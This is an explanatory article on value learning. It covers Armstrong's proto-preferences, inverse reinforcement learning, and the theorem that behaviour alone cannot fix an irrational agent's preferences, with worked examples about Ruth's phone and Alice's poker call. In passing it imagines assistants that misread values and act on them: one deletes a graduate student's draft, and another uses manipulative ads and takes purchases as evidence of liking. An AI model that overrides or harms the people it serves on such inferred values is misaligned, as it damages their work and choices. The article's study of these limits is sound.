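# Proto-preferences and how they build into full preferences

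## Preferences, choices and the task of value learning

Proto-preferences are hypothetical components of preferences. On some accounts of the mind, these small judgements or choices combine into the likes, dislikes and goals that a person can name and act on. The idea comes from work on value learning, in which researchers try to have an AI system infer what people value from evidence, without anyone writing it all down in advance. Much of the discussion goes back to Stuart Armstrong, who was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford when the term took shape in 2018. Whether preferences have parts matters to value learning because the evidence is usually behaviour, and one piece of behaviour can have several conflicting causes in the same person.

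Ruth is at dinner with her husband when her phone buzzes. Her hand is halfway across the table before she notices the sound. She picks up the phone and reads the message, an advertisement for running shoes. Her husband asks why she looked, and she says it might have been the babysitter. Later that night she thinks it over and decides she would rather be someone who doesn't want to look.

Everyday speech would call almost any of this "what Ruth wanted". The movement of her hand is a reflex. Reading the message is a choice, because she took one option while others were open to her. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and Ruth can have one without acting on it or even being aware of it. Her answer to her husband contains a reported preference, that she would rather interrupt dinner than miss the babysitter. That may be true, or she may have made up the explanation on the spot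 and sincerely believe it. Her thought at bedtime is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. A full preference is one stable enough to last from one evening to the next and to guide her in new situations. A single dinner can't show whether she has a full preference about phones.

### Orderings and utility functions

Decision theory starts with a preference ordering, which ranks every option in a set and contains much less detail than the account of Ruth's evening. Suppose Ruth has three options for tomorrow: leave the phone in the hall (H), keep it on the table unread (T), or read whatever message comes in (M). If she likes H best and M least, her ordering is H > T > M. An ordering has to be complete, so for any two options she either prefers one or ranks them equally. It also has to be transitive, so if she prefers H to T and T to M, she prefers H to M.

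A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. For Ruth, H = 3, T = 2 and M = 0 would work. So would 30, 29 and 1, because so far only the order of the numbers matters.

The gaps between utilities matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Ruth can have either T for certain or a coin toss that gives her H or M. If her utilities for H, T and M are 3, 2 and 0, the coin toss is worth half of 3 plus half of 0, or 1.5, so she takes T. If they are 3, 1 and 0, she ranks the three options in the same order but takes the coin toss, because 1.5 is more than 1. Choices between gambles therefore reveal the relative sizes of the gaps. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function. The function's zero point and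 unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

Real people's preferences don't always form an ordering. Ruth might prefer H to T when she thinks about quiet, T to M when she thinks about manners, and M to H when she remembers the babysitter. Each comparison is reasonable on its own, but together they form an intransitive cycle. No utility function fits it, since H would need a higher number than T, T than M, and M than H. If Ruth would pay one euro for every swap to an option she likes better, she could go from H to M, from M to T and from T back to H, and end up where she started with three euros less.

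People violate the axioms of utility theory, and Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites this as probably the best-known objection to modeling human values with utility functions. He is more concerned with what the theory leaves out even when a person is perfectly consistent.

### What economists observe, and what they can ignore

To find out someone's ordering, an economist can watch what the person picks, which gives a revealed preference, or ask, which gives a stated preference (also called a reported preference). At dinner, Ruth's revealed preference was for reading the message. If someone had asked her at bedtime, her stated preference would have been against reading it.

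Observing what people choose can be more reliable than asking them what they want, because people misremember, flatter themselves and lie. It also lets economists skip psychology. Sotala points out that a preference, in the formal sense, is just a function that takes the state of the person and the state of the world and returns a decision. The function is a black box with no internal structure. He considers this a strength for economics, because economists can model behaviour from observed preferences without knowing the reasons behind them. A shop that wants to predict umbrella sales after a price rise needs to know how many people will still buy, but it doesn't need to know whether they buy out of vanity or fear of rain, as long as conditions stay roughly the same.

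The difference between preferences and choices matters a great deal if the aim is to do what people value. One of Sotala's examples, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. A single ranking of "take" above "don't take" leaves out the second desire. Another example is a test of children's self-control called Less Is More. A child sees one tray with five treats and one with two, and gets the treats from the tray that he or she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. If their choices are read strictly as revealed preferences, they prefer two treats to five. Sotala presumes that the children would reject that description, though he notes that the researchers didn't record how they reacted to failing repeatedly. His presumption seems safe, since a child who points at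 the bigger pile against his or her own interest looks a lot like Ruth reaching for the phone.

An economist who treats the mind as a black box can still predict the addict's choices, because the formal definition includes the person's state and so allows one ranking during craving and another during calm. But the definition gives no reason to serve one ranking over the other, and someone trying to help the addict needs that reason.

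New situations cause a different problem. American law traditionally gave landowners unlimited control of the space above their land. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. On Sotala's reading, the narrower rule took away little that landowners cared about and made air travel possible. We can work this out if we know *why* landowners wanted the old rule. If we knew only that they preferred unlimited ownership to limited ownership, we would wrongly conclude that the old rule should stay. A full preference has to carry over to cases like this, so we can't leave out the reasons behind it.

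*The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's book on training language models with human feedback, describes a minority view among economists that preferences, if they exist at all, are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences over their own preferences and over each other's. Some behavioural economists go further and treat "preference" as a convenient tool for capturing a mixture of psychological dispositions, social norms and felt duties. Lambert also separates two questions that revealed preference tends to merge. A choice, such as Ruth's at dinner, answers "what do I want?", while a preference answers "is X better than Y?"

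AI researchers mostly adopted the economists' view of preferences anyway. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who try to learn human preferences from behaviour often take rational choice theory for granted. They assume that behaviour approximately maximises expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent a person's preferences, and that preferences adequately represent values. The paper disputes all three assumptions.

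### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A value-learning system has to learn what people value and then act on it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe an AI assistant that should help a human maximise one or more utility functions that only the human knows, so the assistant has to learn them. The oldest standard technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning.

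Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function, a numerical score on outcomes or actions that a designer writes down. A program then finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a high total score. (A policy is a complete description of what an agent does in every situation.) Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in a paper of 2000, starts from the behaviour and works back to the reward:

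1. Record what the person does in various situations.
2. Assume some rule for how behaviour depends on reward.
3. Find the reward function under which, given that rule, the recorded behaviour would have been likely.

Step 2 does more work than it seems to. The simplest rule says that people always pick the option with the highest reward. Under that rule, if Ruth reads her messages on most evenings and ignores them on others, with nothing else different, the only reward function that fits makes her exactly indifferent. That is plainly too brittle for use on real people. Researchers therefore often assume that people are "noisily rational": they pick better options more often than worse ones, and the more a mistake would cost them, the more rarely they make it. The usual formula is the Boltzmann choice rule, whose name comes from a similar expression in physics:

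P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, R(a) is the reward of that option, and the sum runs over every available option b. β measures how reliably the person chooses options with higher reward. When β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person picks the highest-reward option nearly every time.

Suppose Ruth gets a reward of 2 from reading the message and 1 from leaving it, and β = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so she reads it with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If β were 3, the probability would be about 95%.

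Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards. Over 100 dinners, Ruth reads the message at 73 and leaves it at 27. With two options, the formula implies that the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in reward. The logarithm of 73/27 is very nearly 1, so β times the difference is about 1. The record fits a difference of 1 with β = 1, but it also fits a difference of 2 with β = ½, so it can't distinguish a mild liking that she follows fairly reliably from a stronger liking that she follows less reliably. Researchers can fix β by convention, and any positive β implies that Ruth prefers reading the message.

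The method counted 73 evenings as evidence of what Ruth values, including those on which her hand had started moving before she knew it. It treated the other 27 as noise, though those may have been the evenings when she managed to do what she had decided in bed that she wanted to do. The data didn't include those decisions. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that every departure from the higher reward is a random mistake, when some of them could be acts that Ruth would stand by.

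Current language models depend on a closely related procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares two answers from a model and marks the better one. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, a case with no correct answer. Developers then train a reward model, a program that scores texts so that the recorded judgements come out likely, commonly using the two-option form of the Boltzmann rule, known here as the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert calls this highly related to inverse reinforcement learning, though he finds that papers on learning from human feedback rarely mention that older field. He also observes that people's preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row, although the procedure treats each judgement as independent.

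An AI system might avoid these problems by learning Ruth's lapses along with her rewards. According to FHI's summary, a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considers a system that learns a person's values and biases at the same time. Armstrong concluded that behaviour cannot determine the preferences of someone who may be irrational without further assumptions.

### Preferences with parts

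Such assumptions could come from what goes on inside the person. The hierarchical account, so far a loose hypothesis about people, holds that a preference forms out of simpler, earlier processes. Before Ruth can rank reading above not reading, these processes have to make the buzz stand out from the conversation, represent the two courses of action, and mark one of them as better. Each of these steps might operate independently, and later steps, such as explaining herself to her husband or regretting it at bedtime, might build on the earlier ones or work against them. If that is right, an observer who could identify these steps would have grounds for telling a mistake from something the person wanted.

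The word "proto-preference" took on this sense in the comments under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a 2018 post by Armstrong on LessWrong. The post concerns a "non-human Alice", an imaginary agent who acts exactly like a human but has different motives. One of the comments links to another post of Armstrong's, dated 17 July 2018, so that part of the exchange can't be older. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, which he published the same day, still uses the term "model fragments". Under the non-human Alice post, he described his project as finding "components of preferences or proto-preferences" in the human brain and combining them in a way that respects people's meta-preferences.

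Another participant had taken "proto-preference" to mean a person's preferences in the moment, before any reflection, and asked for a definition. In the thread, Armstrong defined it as a judgement of better or worse that a person makes within a mental model of some situation. A different commenter, offering a second definition, looked for the source of preferences at a lower level, in choices made during perception before the person is aware of any options.

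The two senses lead to different readings of Ruth's evening. Armstrong wrote in the same thread that he did not think reflexes embodied values at all, but that people's attitudes to their own reflexes were valid meta-preferences. On that view, Ruth's annoyance at the movement of her hand is evidence of what she values, but the movement itself is not. On the other commenter's view, her preferences were already forming before her hand moved, when the buzz stood out from the talk at the table.

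## Why behaviour alone does not fix a person's preferences

Both readings of Ruth's evening rely on the processes that produced her behaviour. Armstrong considers these processes because of a theorem he and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Suppose an AI system knows Ruth's entire policy, so it can predict what she would do in any situation. Watching her for longer would teach it nothing, yet the theorem shows that it would still need further assumptions to work out what she wants.

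### One policy, many explanations

The argument treats Ruth's policy as the product of two things. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. All of Ruth's impulsiveness, forgetfulness and false beliefs belong to the planner. (The Boltzmann rule is a planner too.) If π stands for the policy that the system observes, a planner-reward pair (p, R) fits when

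p(R) = π

That is one equation with two unknowns. If you know only that two numbers add up to ten, you can't work out either one. In the same way, a system can't determine R from π if p is unknown.

Suppose Ruth always reads her messages at dinner, where the phone lies next to her plate, and always leaves them unread at the cinema, where it is in her bag. She has two actions, read and leave. Here are four pairs that fit:

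| Pair | Rewards at dinner | Rewards at the cinema | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | read 1, leave 0 | read 0, leave 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | read −1, leave 0 | read 0, leave −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | read 0, leave 0 | read 0, leave 0 | Reads at dinner and leaves at the cinema, whatever the rewards |
| Impulsive | read 0, leave 1 | read 0, leave 1 | Reads if the phone is within reach, otherwise takes the higher reward |

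All four pairs produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the greedy, anti-rational and indifferent ones degenerate, because anyone can construct them mechanically from π. The greedy reward function gives a point for whatever Ruth was going to do. The anti-rational pair puts a minus sign on both halves of the greedy one, so Ruth wants the opposite of everything she does and always chooses the worst way to get it. In the indifferent pair, she wants nothing and acts by rote. Only the impulsive pair resembles how a friend might describe Ruth.

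An assistant could predict Ruth's behaviour equally well with any of these pairs, but how it helped her would vary greatly depending on which pair it believed. If it believed the greedy pair, it would read her messages out at dinner. If it believed the anti-rational pair, it would hide the phone at dinner and hand it to her at the cinema. If it believed the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything, and if it believed the impulsive pair, it would leave the phone in the hall.

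Any reward function, not just these four, is compatible with π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. That is the whole proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial.

This ambiguity matters because the assistant can't avoid its consequences by hedging. Suppose the assistant decides whether Ruth sees a message, and one option is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but it has no idea which. A wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one, a shortfall called regret. If the assistant tosses a coin, Ruth gets 0 on average, so the expected regret is 1, and no policy has lower expected regret under both possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow the general version of this result from work by Tom Everitt and others on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at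 least half of the worst regret possible.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. The scale of the rewards is arbitrary, but this is harmless because it doesn't affect how the options rank. A single environment may reveal too little about a person, but the system can watch her in more environments. That doesn't help against the degenerate pairs, because π already specifies what she does in every situation.

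### What simplicity can and can't rule out

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists have a standard remedy for contrived explanations, which is to prefer the simplest one that fits. This is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their main result is that the razor doesn't solve the problem, and the argument is short:

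1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a few extra symbols.
2. A program for π becomes a program for a degenerate pair with a few more symbols. "Ignore the reward and do this" gives the indifferent pair. "Give a point to whatever π would do, then take the highest score" gives the greedy one.
3. So every degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

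If the simplest pair took a million bits and the extra instructions took 200, the degenerate pairs would need at most 1,000,200 bits. Flipping the sign of the reward in the correct pair and making the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given also produces a pair that fits Ruth's behaviour and is almost as short. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what Ruth wants from the opposite of what she wants.

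The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol 0 and everything else is very long. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the conversions in steps 1 and 2, and the flip of signs, take little code. That seems fair for any language people use.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the degenerate pairs are *simpler* than the correct one, and they support this informally. A pair that matches human judgement has to specify every bias in detail. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also differ between cultures and individuals, and people's judgements of their own values can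 shift with the order of the questions, so anyone who settles on one pair makes many choices that π doesn't determine. People have also looked for a simple rule that turns behaviour into preferences for a very long time, and they haven't found one.

This mostly shows that the correct pair is long. But π is long too, since the chocolate and the wine are part of what people do. If Ruth's brain works by running something like the impulsive planner on something like the impulsive reward function, the shortest program for her behaviour may work that way as well, and the correct pair would be about as short as any. This conjecture is only plausible, but the result about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

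Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. If the measure penalises running time as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still not ruled out, because it runs about as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes pairs in which one of them contains almost all the complexity, but a pair that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest can still meet the requirement. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who reposted Armstrong's account of the theorem in a series on value learning, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it only suggestive about how machine-learning systems favour simple models.

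Readers of that post asked why a few obvious constraints wouldn't be enough. One had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves with it. That observation, combined with the premise that people mostly do what they want, rules out many absurd reward functions. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad candidate is easy to reject, but replied that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He added that someone who keeps adding constraints until only the right one is left has in effect written it by hand. The reader still expected a system to generalise from a reasonable number of examples. Neither had a demonstration, and the theorem doesn't address how many assumptions are needed, which is an empirical question.

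### Alice's call

Even plausible explanations of the same behaviour can conflict. In the same post, Armstrong describes an agent whose complete program is to press one button over and over, change to another button when an outsider flips a switch, and change back when the outsider flips it again. Perhaps it wants the original button and the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wanted the other button all along and the switch frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same problem with a system that shows people manipulative ads and infers from their purchases that they really like the product.

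Armstrong's more human example is a hand of poker, which he presented in the LessWrong post *Poker example* and credited to Xavier O'Rourke. In the version in his paper with Mindermann, Alice holds two kings, and the five cards she shares with Bob are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice can either fold or call, in which case they compare hands, and she chooses to call.

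If Alice called because she wants money, she must have relied on the cards and expected to win. But she may want Bob and think that a big win would put him in a good mood for later, in which case she must have relied on his confidence and expected to lose. Suppose calling wins or loses her €100 and folding is worth zero. If she wants money and puts her chance of winning at 90%, calling is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 to her. If she instead values Bob's winnings as much as a money-lover would value her own, and puts her chance of winning at 10%, calling is again worth 80. Her call rules out that she wants money and expects to lose, and that she wants Bob and expects to win, but it doesn't show which of the two remaining combinations of motive and belief is hers.

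Asking her may not help, since people have strong reasons to lie about both poker strategy and sexual attraction. Her earlier play may not help either. Even if she was betting aggressively to win money, she might have done so because Bob would enjoy a final victory more against a worthy opponent.

We could observe more of Alice's behaviour than one evening at the card table, such as how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts this but argues that those observations settle the matter only because we interpret them with a detailed model of people. For example, we mostly agree on when someone is angry, and we agree that drink impairs judgement. Without that model, the theorem applies again. The post describes a non-human Alice who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly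 as a money-loving Alice would, including in what she confides to her friends, so her behaviour doesn't reveal what she wants.

Armstrong calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people's assumptions about one another are so similar that an AI system could extract and use them. Those assumptions would also be more useful than any one person's values, since a system that had them could work out anyone's values.

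A participant in the thread objected that this only moves the problem. The assumptions people use to interpret each other are as unidentifiable as the preferences themselves, because a system would have to infer them from human behaviour too. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but he didn't think either task was insoluble. Another concern was that if people misjudge what someone values, a system that copies their way of judging may copy the mistake. Armstrong's account is a good explanation of why people manage to understand each other, but it doesn't yet give a machine a way to do the same.

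### Learning the bias along with the reward

Some researchers have tried to find out how few assumptions are needed to infer preferences from behaviour. Shah and his co-authors give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A system that wrongly attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

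Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner so that they would not have to choose a bias in advance. They tested it on simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks. Half of the agents also acted partly at random.

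Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar grids. This assumption still allows the anti-rational pair, so they added another. In one method, they assumed that the agent is close to optimal and first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. In another, they gave the system the true rewards for some of the grids.

They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. These are the averages over all the agents:

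| What the method assumes about the agent | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Close to optimal, exact bias learned | 86% |
| Rewards known in some grids, planner learned | 90% |
| Planner and reward learned together, no head start | 2.6% |

The version without a head start nevertheless predicted the agents' moves better. In new grids with rearranged walls, it predicted 72% of the moves of perfectly rational agents, against 64% for the version with the head start. It therefore modelled their behaviour very well but captured almost nothing about their goals, which is the combination the theorem allows.

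Shah and colleagues had reservations about their own method because its neural network was only an approximate planner. For perfectly rational agents, an exact planner raised the score from about 87% to 98%, and they judged that the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning biases. But the same exact planner scored under 9% on agents whose only flaw was noise, so their judgement depends on which agents are considered, and none of the agents were people.

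A later method does much better on the same test. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour. It came close to the maximum score with every type of agent in the grid. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that was supposed to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal, never picking anything up. A policy trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards, while the methods that imitate behaviour made no progress.

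In a simpler reaching task, some of the arms reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case for the mirror image of the goal. Such an arm is close to anti-rational. The system learned to correct for the error because the known rewards revealed it.

This method is hard to apply to people because it needs known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues took theirs from a simulator, and they list estimating rewards from sparse annotations, stated preferences or facial expressions as an open problem. Their guarantee also requires that new behaviour come from the same distribution as the training examples. Nobody has a record of Ruth's evenings labelled with what she really wanted, and anyone compiling one would have to decide whether reading at dinner was a lapse.

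### How much of the reward is left open

Other researchers assume a planner and then ask how far the behaviour narrows down the reward. Joar Skalse and his co-authors have studied this as *partial identifiability*, where the data rule out some reward functions but leave a set of others that fit equally well. The ambiguity matters only if the remaining reward functions imply different choices about what to do next.

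Suppose Ruth's reward function includes a bonus of 5 each time she picks up her phone and a penalty of 5 each time she puts it down. If every evening ends with the phone back on the table, the two cancel out. Her total reward for any evening, and so her best plan, is the same as it would be without them, so even an observer who sees her plan perfectly can't tell whether they are there. This makes no difference for predicting her evenings, but it matters once an assistant can put the phone down for her. If the assistant believes the bonus is there, it should get her to pick the phone up all night, since she gains 5 each time and never incurs the penalty.

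One can also pick a single reward function from the set by convention, for instance by fixing the reward of one reference action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops a general method for doing this when agents' choices contain a certain kind of random noise. If real behaviour doesn't fit that noise model, the method still returns a single reward function, but it may not be the agent's own.

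*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends partial identifiability from rewards to an agent's beliefs about how the world works. It aims to bound what an AI agent might do in conditions that nobody has observed. Alice's poker hand presents the same problem, since different combinations of beliefs and wishes could explain her call. All of this work makes the uncertainty manageable by assuming something about how the agent chooses, but the original theorem is about people for whom we can't take such an assumption for granted.

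### Assumptions, evidence and the inside of the agent

Any solution has to use something besides π. The most direct is to state explicitly the missing assumptions about what counts as a person's preference or mistake, which no observation of behaviour can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and see the need for them as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. "People are fairly good at getting what they want" is a normative assumption, and in the grid experiment it made the difference between 2.6% and 86%. It rules out the anti-rational Ruth, but it doesn't tell us whether the Ruth who reads at dinner is enjoying herself or giving in.

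Adding what Ruth says at bedtime as evidence does not by itself show which pair is right. π covers every situation, including the one in which her husband asks her a question, so her answers are already part of the behaviour that all the pairs fit. We can construct an indifferent Ruth who reads her messages and later regrets it aloud as easily as one who keeps quiet. Her words are evidence about R only if we assume that they usually express it. People constantly make that assumption about each other, and it works well except when someone has a reason to deceive.

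The remaining option is to look inside the agent. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* uses example programs for Alice to show how different goals can lie behind the same outputs. One program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is good, while another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is bad. Even when the program is known, someone has to assume that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that, and that some part of the program counts as wanting. For example, the whole program of the agent with the buttons is known, but its wishes are still open to dispute. Armstrong chose to look inside the agent anyway, and he proposed proto-preferences as what to look for inside a person.

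## Proto-preferences as judgements inside mental models

In the comments under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong defines a proto-preference as a person's mental model together with a label they apply within it. The model represents all or part of a real or hypothetical situation. The label marks some action, outcome or possibility as better or worse than another, or sometimes simply as good or bad.

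When the phone buzzes, Ruth might briefly imagine the babysitter trying to reach her, and judge that reading the message is better than leaving it. Her proto-preference consists of the imagined scene and this judgement, which means very little without the scene. If she had imagined an advertisement, she would probably have judged reading to be worse. The two judgements wouldn't contradict each other, because they belong to different mental models.

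The models can cover more than the present moment. One participant in the thread worried that an AI system built on people's momentary wishes would prevent moral improvement. Armstrong shared the fear, but he counted "I want everyone to live happy worthwhile lives" as a valid proto-preference.

Ruth's thought at bedtime also fits the definition. Her mental model contains herself and her habit instead of a phone and a message, and she labels one version of herself as better. Armstrong therefore treats preferences and meta-preferences as the same type of thing, differing only in what the model is about. An AI system that could find one could in principle find the other by the same method, although that wouldn't settle which should take priority when they conflict.

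Armstrong had used the names "model fragments" and "proto-preferences" before he acknowledged in *Partial preferences and models* (March 2019) that he had been inconsistent and said he would stick with "partial". The names don't mean quite the same thing, because some of the model fragments contain no judgement of better or worse.

### Fragments and how to find them

Armstrong calls them fragments because people rarely hold a complete model of anything in mind. Someone thinks "he's being silly", uses the thought, and forgets it a moment later. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists several kinds:

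- a statement about reward, such as wanting chocolate now
- a statement about rationality, such as being irrational around certain people
- a comparison of two actions, such as starting a paper trail instead of relying on spoken instructions
- a judgement of one action against some unstated standard, such as the advice to compliment your lover often
- the same kinds of judgement about outcomes, such as thinking that the second prize is actually better
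- surprise at an event or at what someone did, such as a friend's move to France

People have such thoughts about themselves and about others, and they can also judge one person's action from another person's point of view. In terms of the theorem, thoughts about reward help determine R, and thoughts about rationality help determine the planner. Only a fragment with a better-or-worse label is a proto-preference, but an AI system would need the other fragments too, because a thought like "I'm irrational around them" affects how the system should interpret the person's behaviour.

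Armstrong proposes three ways to get at the fragments. The most direct is to read the person's inner model. Another is to watch for regret and surprise, which occur when reality differs from what the person's model predicted. If Ruth's face falls when she sees the running shoes, she was probably expecting something else. Armstrong compares this method to temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its predictions using the difference between successive estimates. The third is to trust certain statements made in certain circumstances. A sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than an insecure employee on stage in front of the whole office.

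Only direct access uses information beyond behaviour. We can learn from Ruth's falling face, or from her words, only after we decide which expressions count as regret and which circumstances make people honest. Armstrong acknowledges that we will probably decide this by introspecting and using our own models of people.

He still saw an advantage in a definition that doesn't mention any particular method of measurement. Stated preferences, observed choices, brain scans and other people's guesses then all become imperfect ways to measure the same thing. We can ask when each one is unreliable, as a stated preference is when the speaker has a reason to lie.

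### Different programs, same call

To show what direct access could add, Armstrong wrote out Alice's poker decision as a short program. It calculates

P_win = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂

Here h₁ is an estimate of Alice's chance of winning based on her cards and the shared cards, as if Bob's hand were random. h₂ is an estimate based on how Bob behaves. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each of them gets. Suppose that her full house makes h₁ = 0.9 and Bob's confidence makes h₂ = 0.1. Whether she calls then depends on a and on whether the program calls when P_win is high or when it is low:

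| Rule | a = 1, only the cards count | a = 0, only Bob's manner counts |
|---|---|---|
| Call if P_win is above 0.5 | 0.9, so Alice calls | 0.1, so Alice folds |
| Call if P_win is below 0.5 | 0.9, so Alice folds | 0.1, so Alice calls |

Alice calls in the top left cell because she expects to win, and in the bottom right because she expects to lose. Someone watching the game sees the same call in both cases, but someone who can read the program can tell which version of Alice is playing.

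These two programs match only on hands like this one. If Bob looked nervous, h₂ would rise, and the Alice who wants to lose would fold while the other still called. We could therefore tell them apart by watching a few more hands, without inspecting the programs. The full problem requires programs that agree on every hand, and such a pair isn't hard to write. Suppose the Alice who wants to lose looks only at the cards but rates them backwards, so that a full house gives 0.1 and a hopeless hand gives 0.9, and she calls when the number is below 0.5. She now plays every hand exactly as the money-loving Alice does, because she wants to lose but is always wrong about which hands will lose.

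The impossibility result doesn't cover this case, because it applies when the policy is the only evidence. The upside-down program has the same policy as the money-lover's but contains a different quantity, which is extra information. Armstrong combines this information with the normative assumption that the judgements inside a person's models, when properly combined, correspond to what the person actually prefers. No brain scan could confirm this assumption, but it is much more specific than "people are fairly good at getting what they want". An observer who can recognise the judgements could use it to distinguish the Ruth who enjoys reading at dinner from the Ruth who gives in.

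They are hard to recognise. The upside-down number could be a wrong estimate of Alice's chance of winning or a correct estimate of her chance of losing. If it is the latter, she calls when she is unlikely to lose, so she wants money after all. Armstrong noticed a similar problem with h₂. If Alice thinks of Bob as a bluffer, she may take his confidence as a sign of a *bad* hand, and a number that seemed to track her chance of winning would track her chance of losing.

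He answers this by looking at how the quantity connects to everything else. If h₂ moves in the right direction each time Bob reveals his cards, or if it also rises when Alice's own cards are better, we have more reason to call it an estimate of her chances. He makes the same point with Codenames, a game in which Bob gives a one-word clue and Alice has to guess which word he means. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", but Alice picks "New York" because it is on the coast. If her idea of Bob's associations is bad and gets worse with every round, she might be trying to lose. But if that idea belongs to a larger model of Bob, which she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it makes more sense to conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing.

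*Learning human preferences*, a later post by Armstrong, clarifies the limits of looking inside an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's inputs and outputs. White-box knowledge adds its algorithm, but without labels, which one reader compared to source code with every variable name replaced by a random string. Structured white-box knowledge adds the labels, so we know which module holds beliefs and which holds preferences. Direct access to a brain would give us white-box knowledge at best, and many labellings fit the same white box. We could swap "beliefs" and "preferences", or attach both labels to wiring that only passes signals along and call the rest of the brain the "action selector". The second labelling is the indifferent pair again, and a preference for simplicity again favours it over a sensible labelling, because it needs no boundaries between real modules.

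Armstrong's remedy is to add more assumptions about beliefs and preferences, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that sudden changes in preferences tend to come with personal crises, and that red faces and shouting are signs of anger. In his optimistic scenario, a few such assumptions let an AI system divide a brain into plausible parts. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled to separate, even with many examples. He regards the choice between these scenarios as an empirical question.

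A reader asked whether preferences might be a function of many quantities inside the agent, with no single variable being a preference, and whether that function might exist only in the heads of observers. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way in which we interpret an agent, though he thought they could still be a natural one. This is a considerable concession, because if the labelling happens only in the observer, the 2018 definition doesn't pick out anything in the person. The definition is safer for judgements that people consciously make, such as "that was embarrassing", because something in the person's head presumably corresponds to the thought.

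### One-step hypotheticals

At any given moment a person makes very few judgements. While Ruth listens to her husband, she isn't thinking about her taste in music or her politics, but she could answer a question about either. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, also by Armstrong, is an attempt to include these accessible but inactive preferences.

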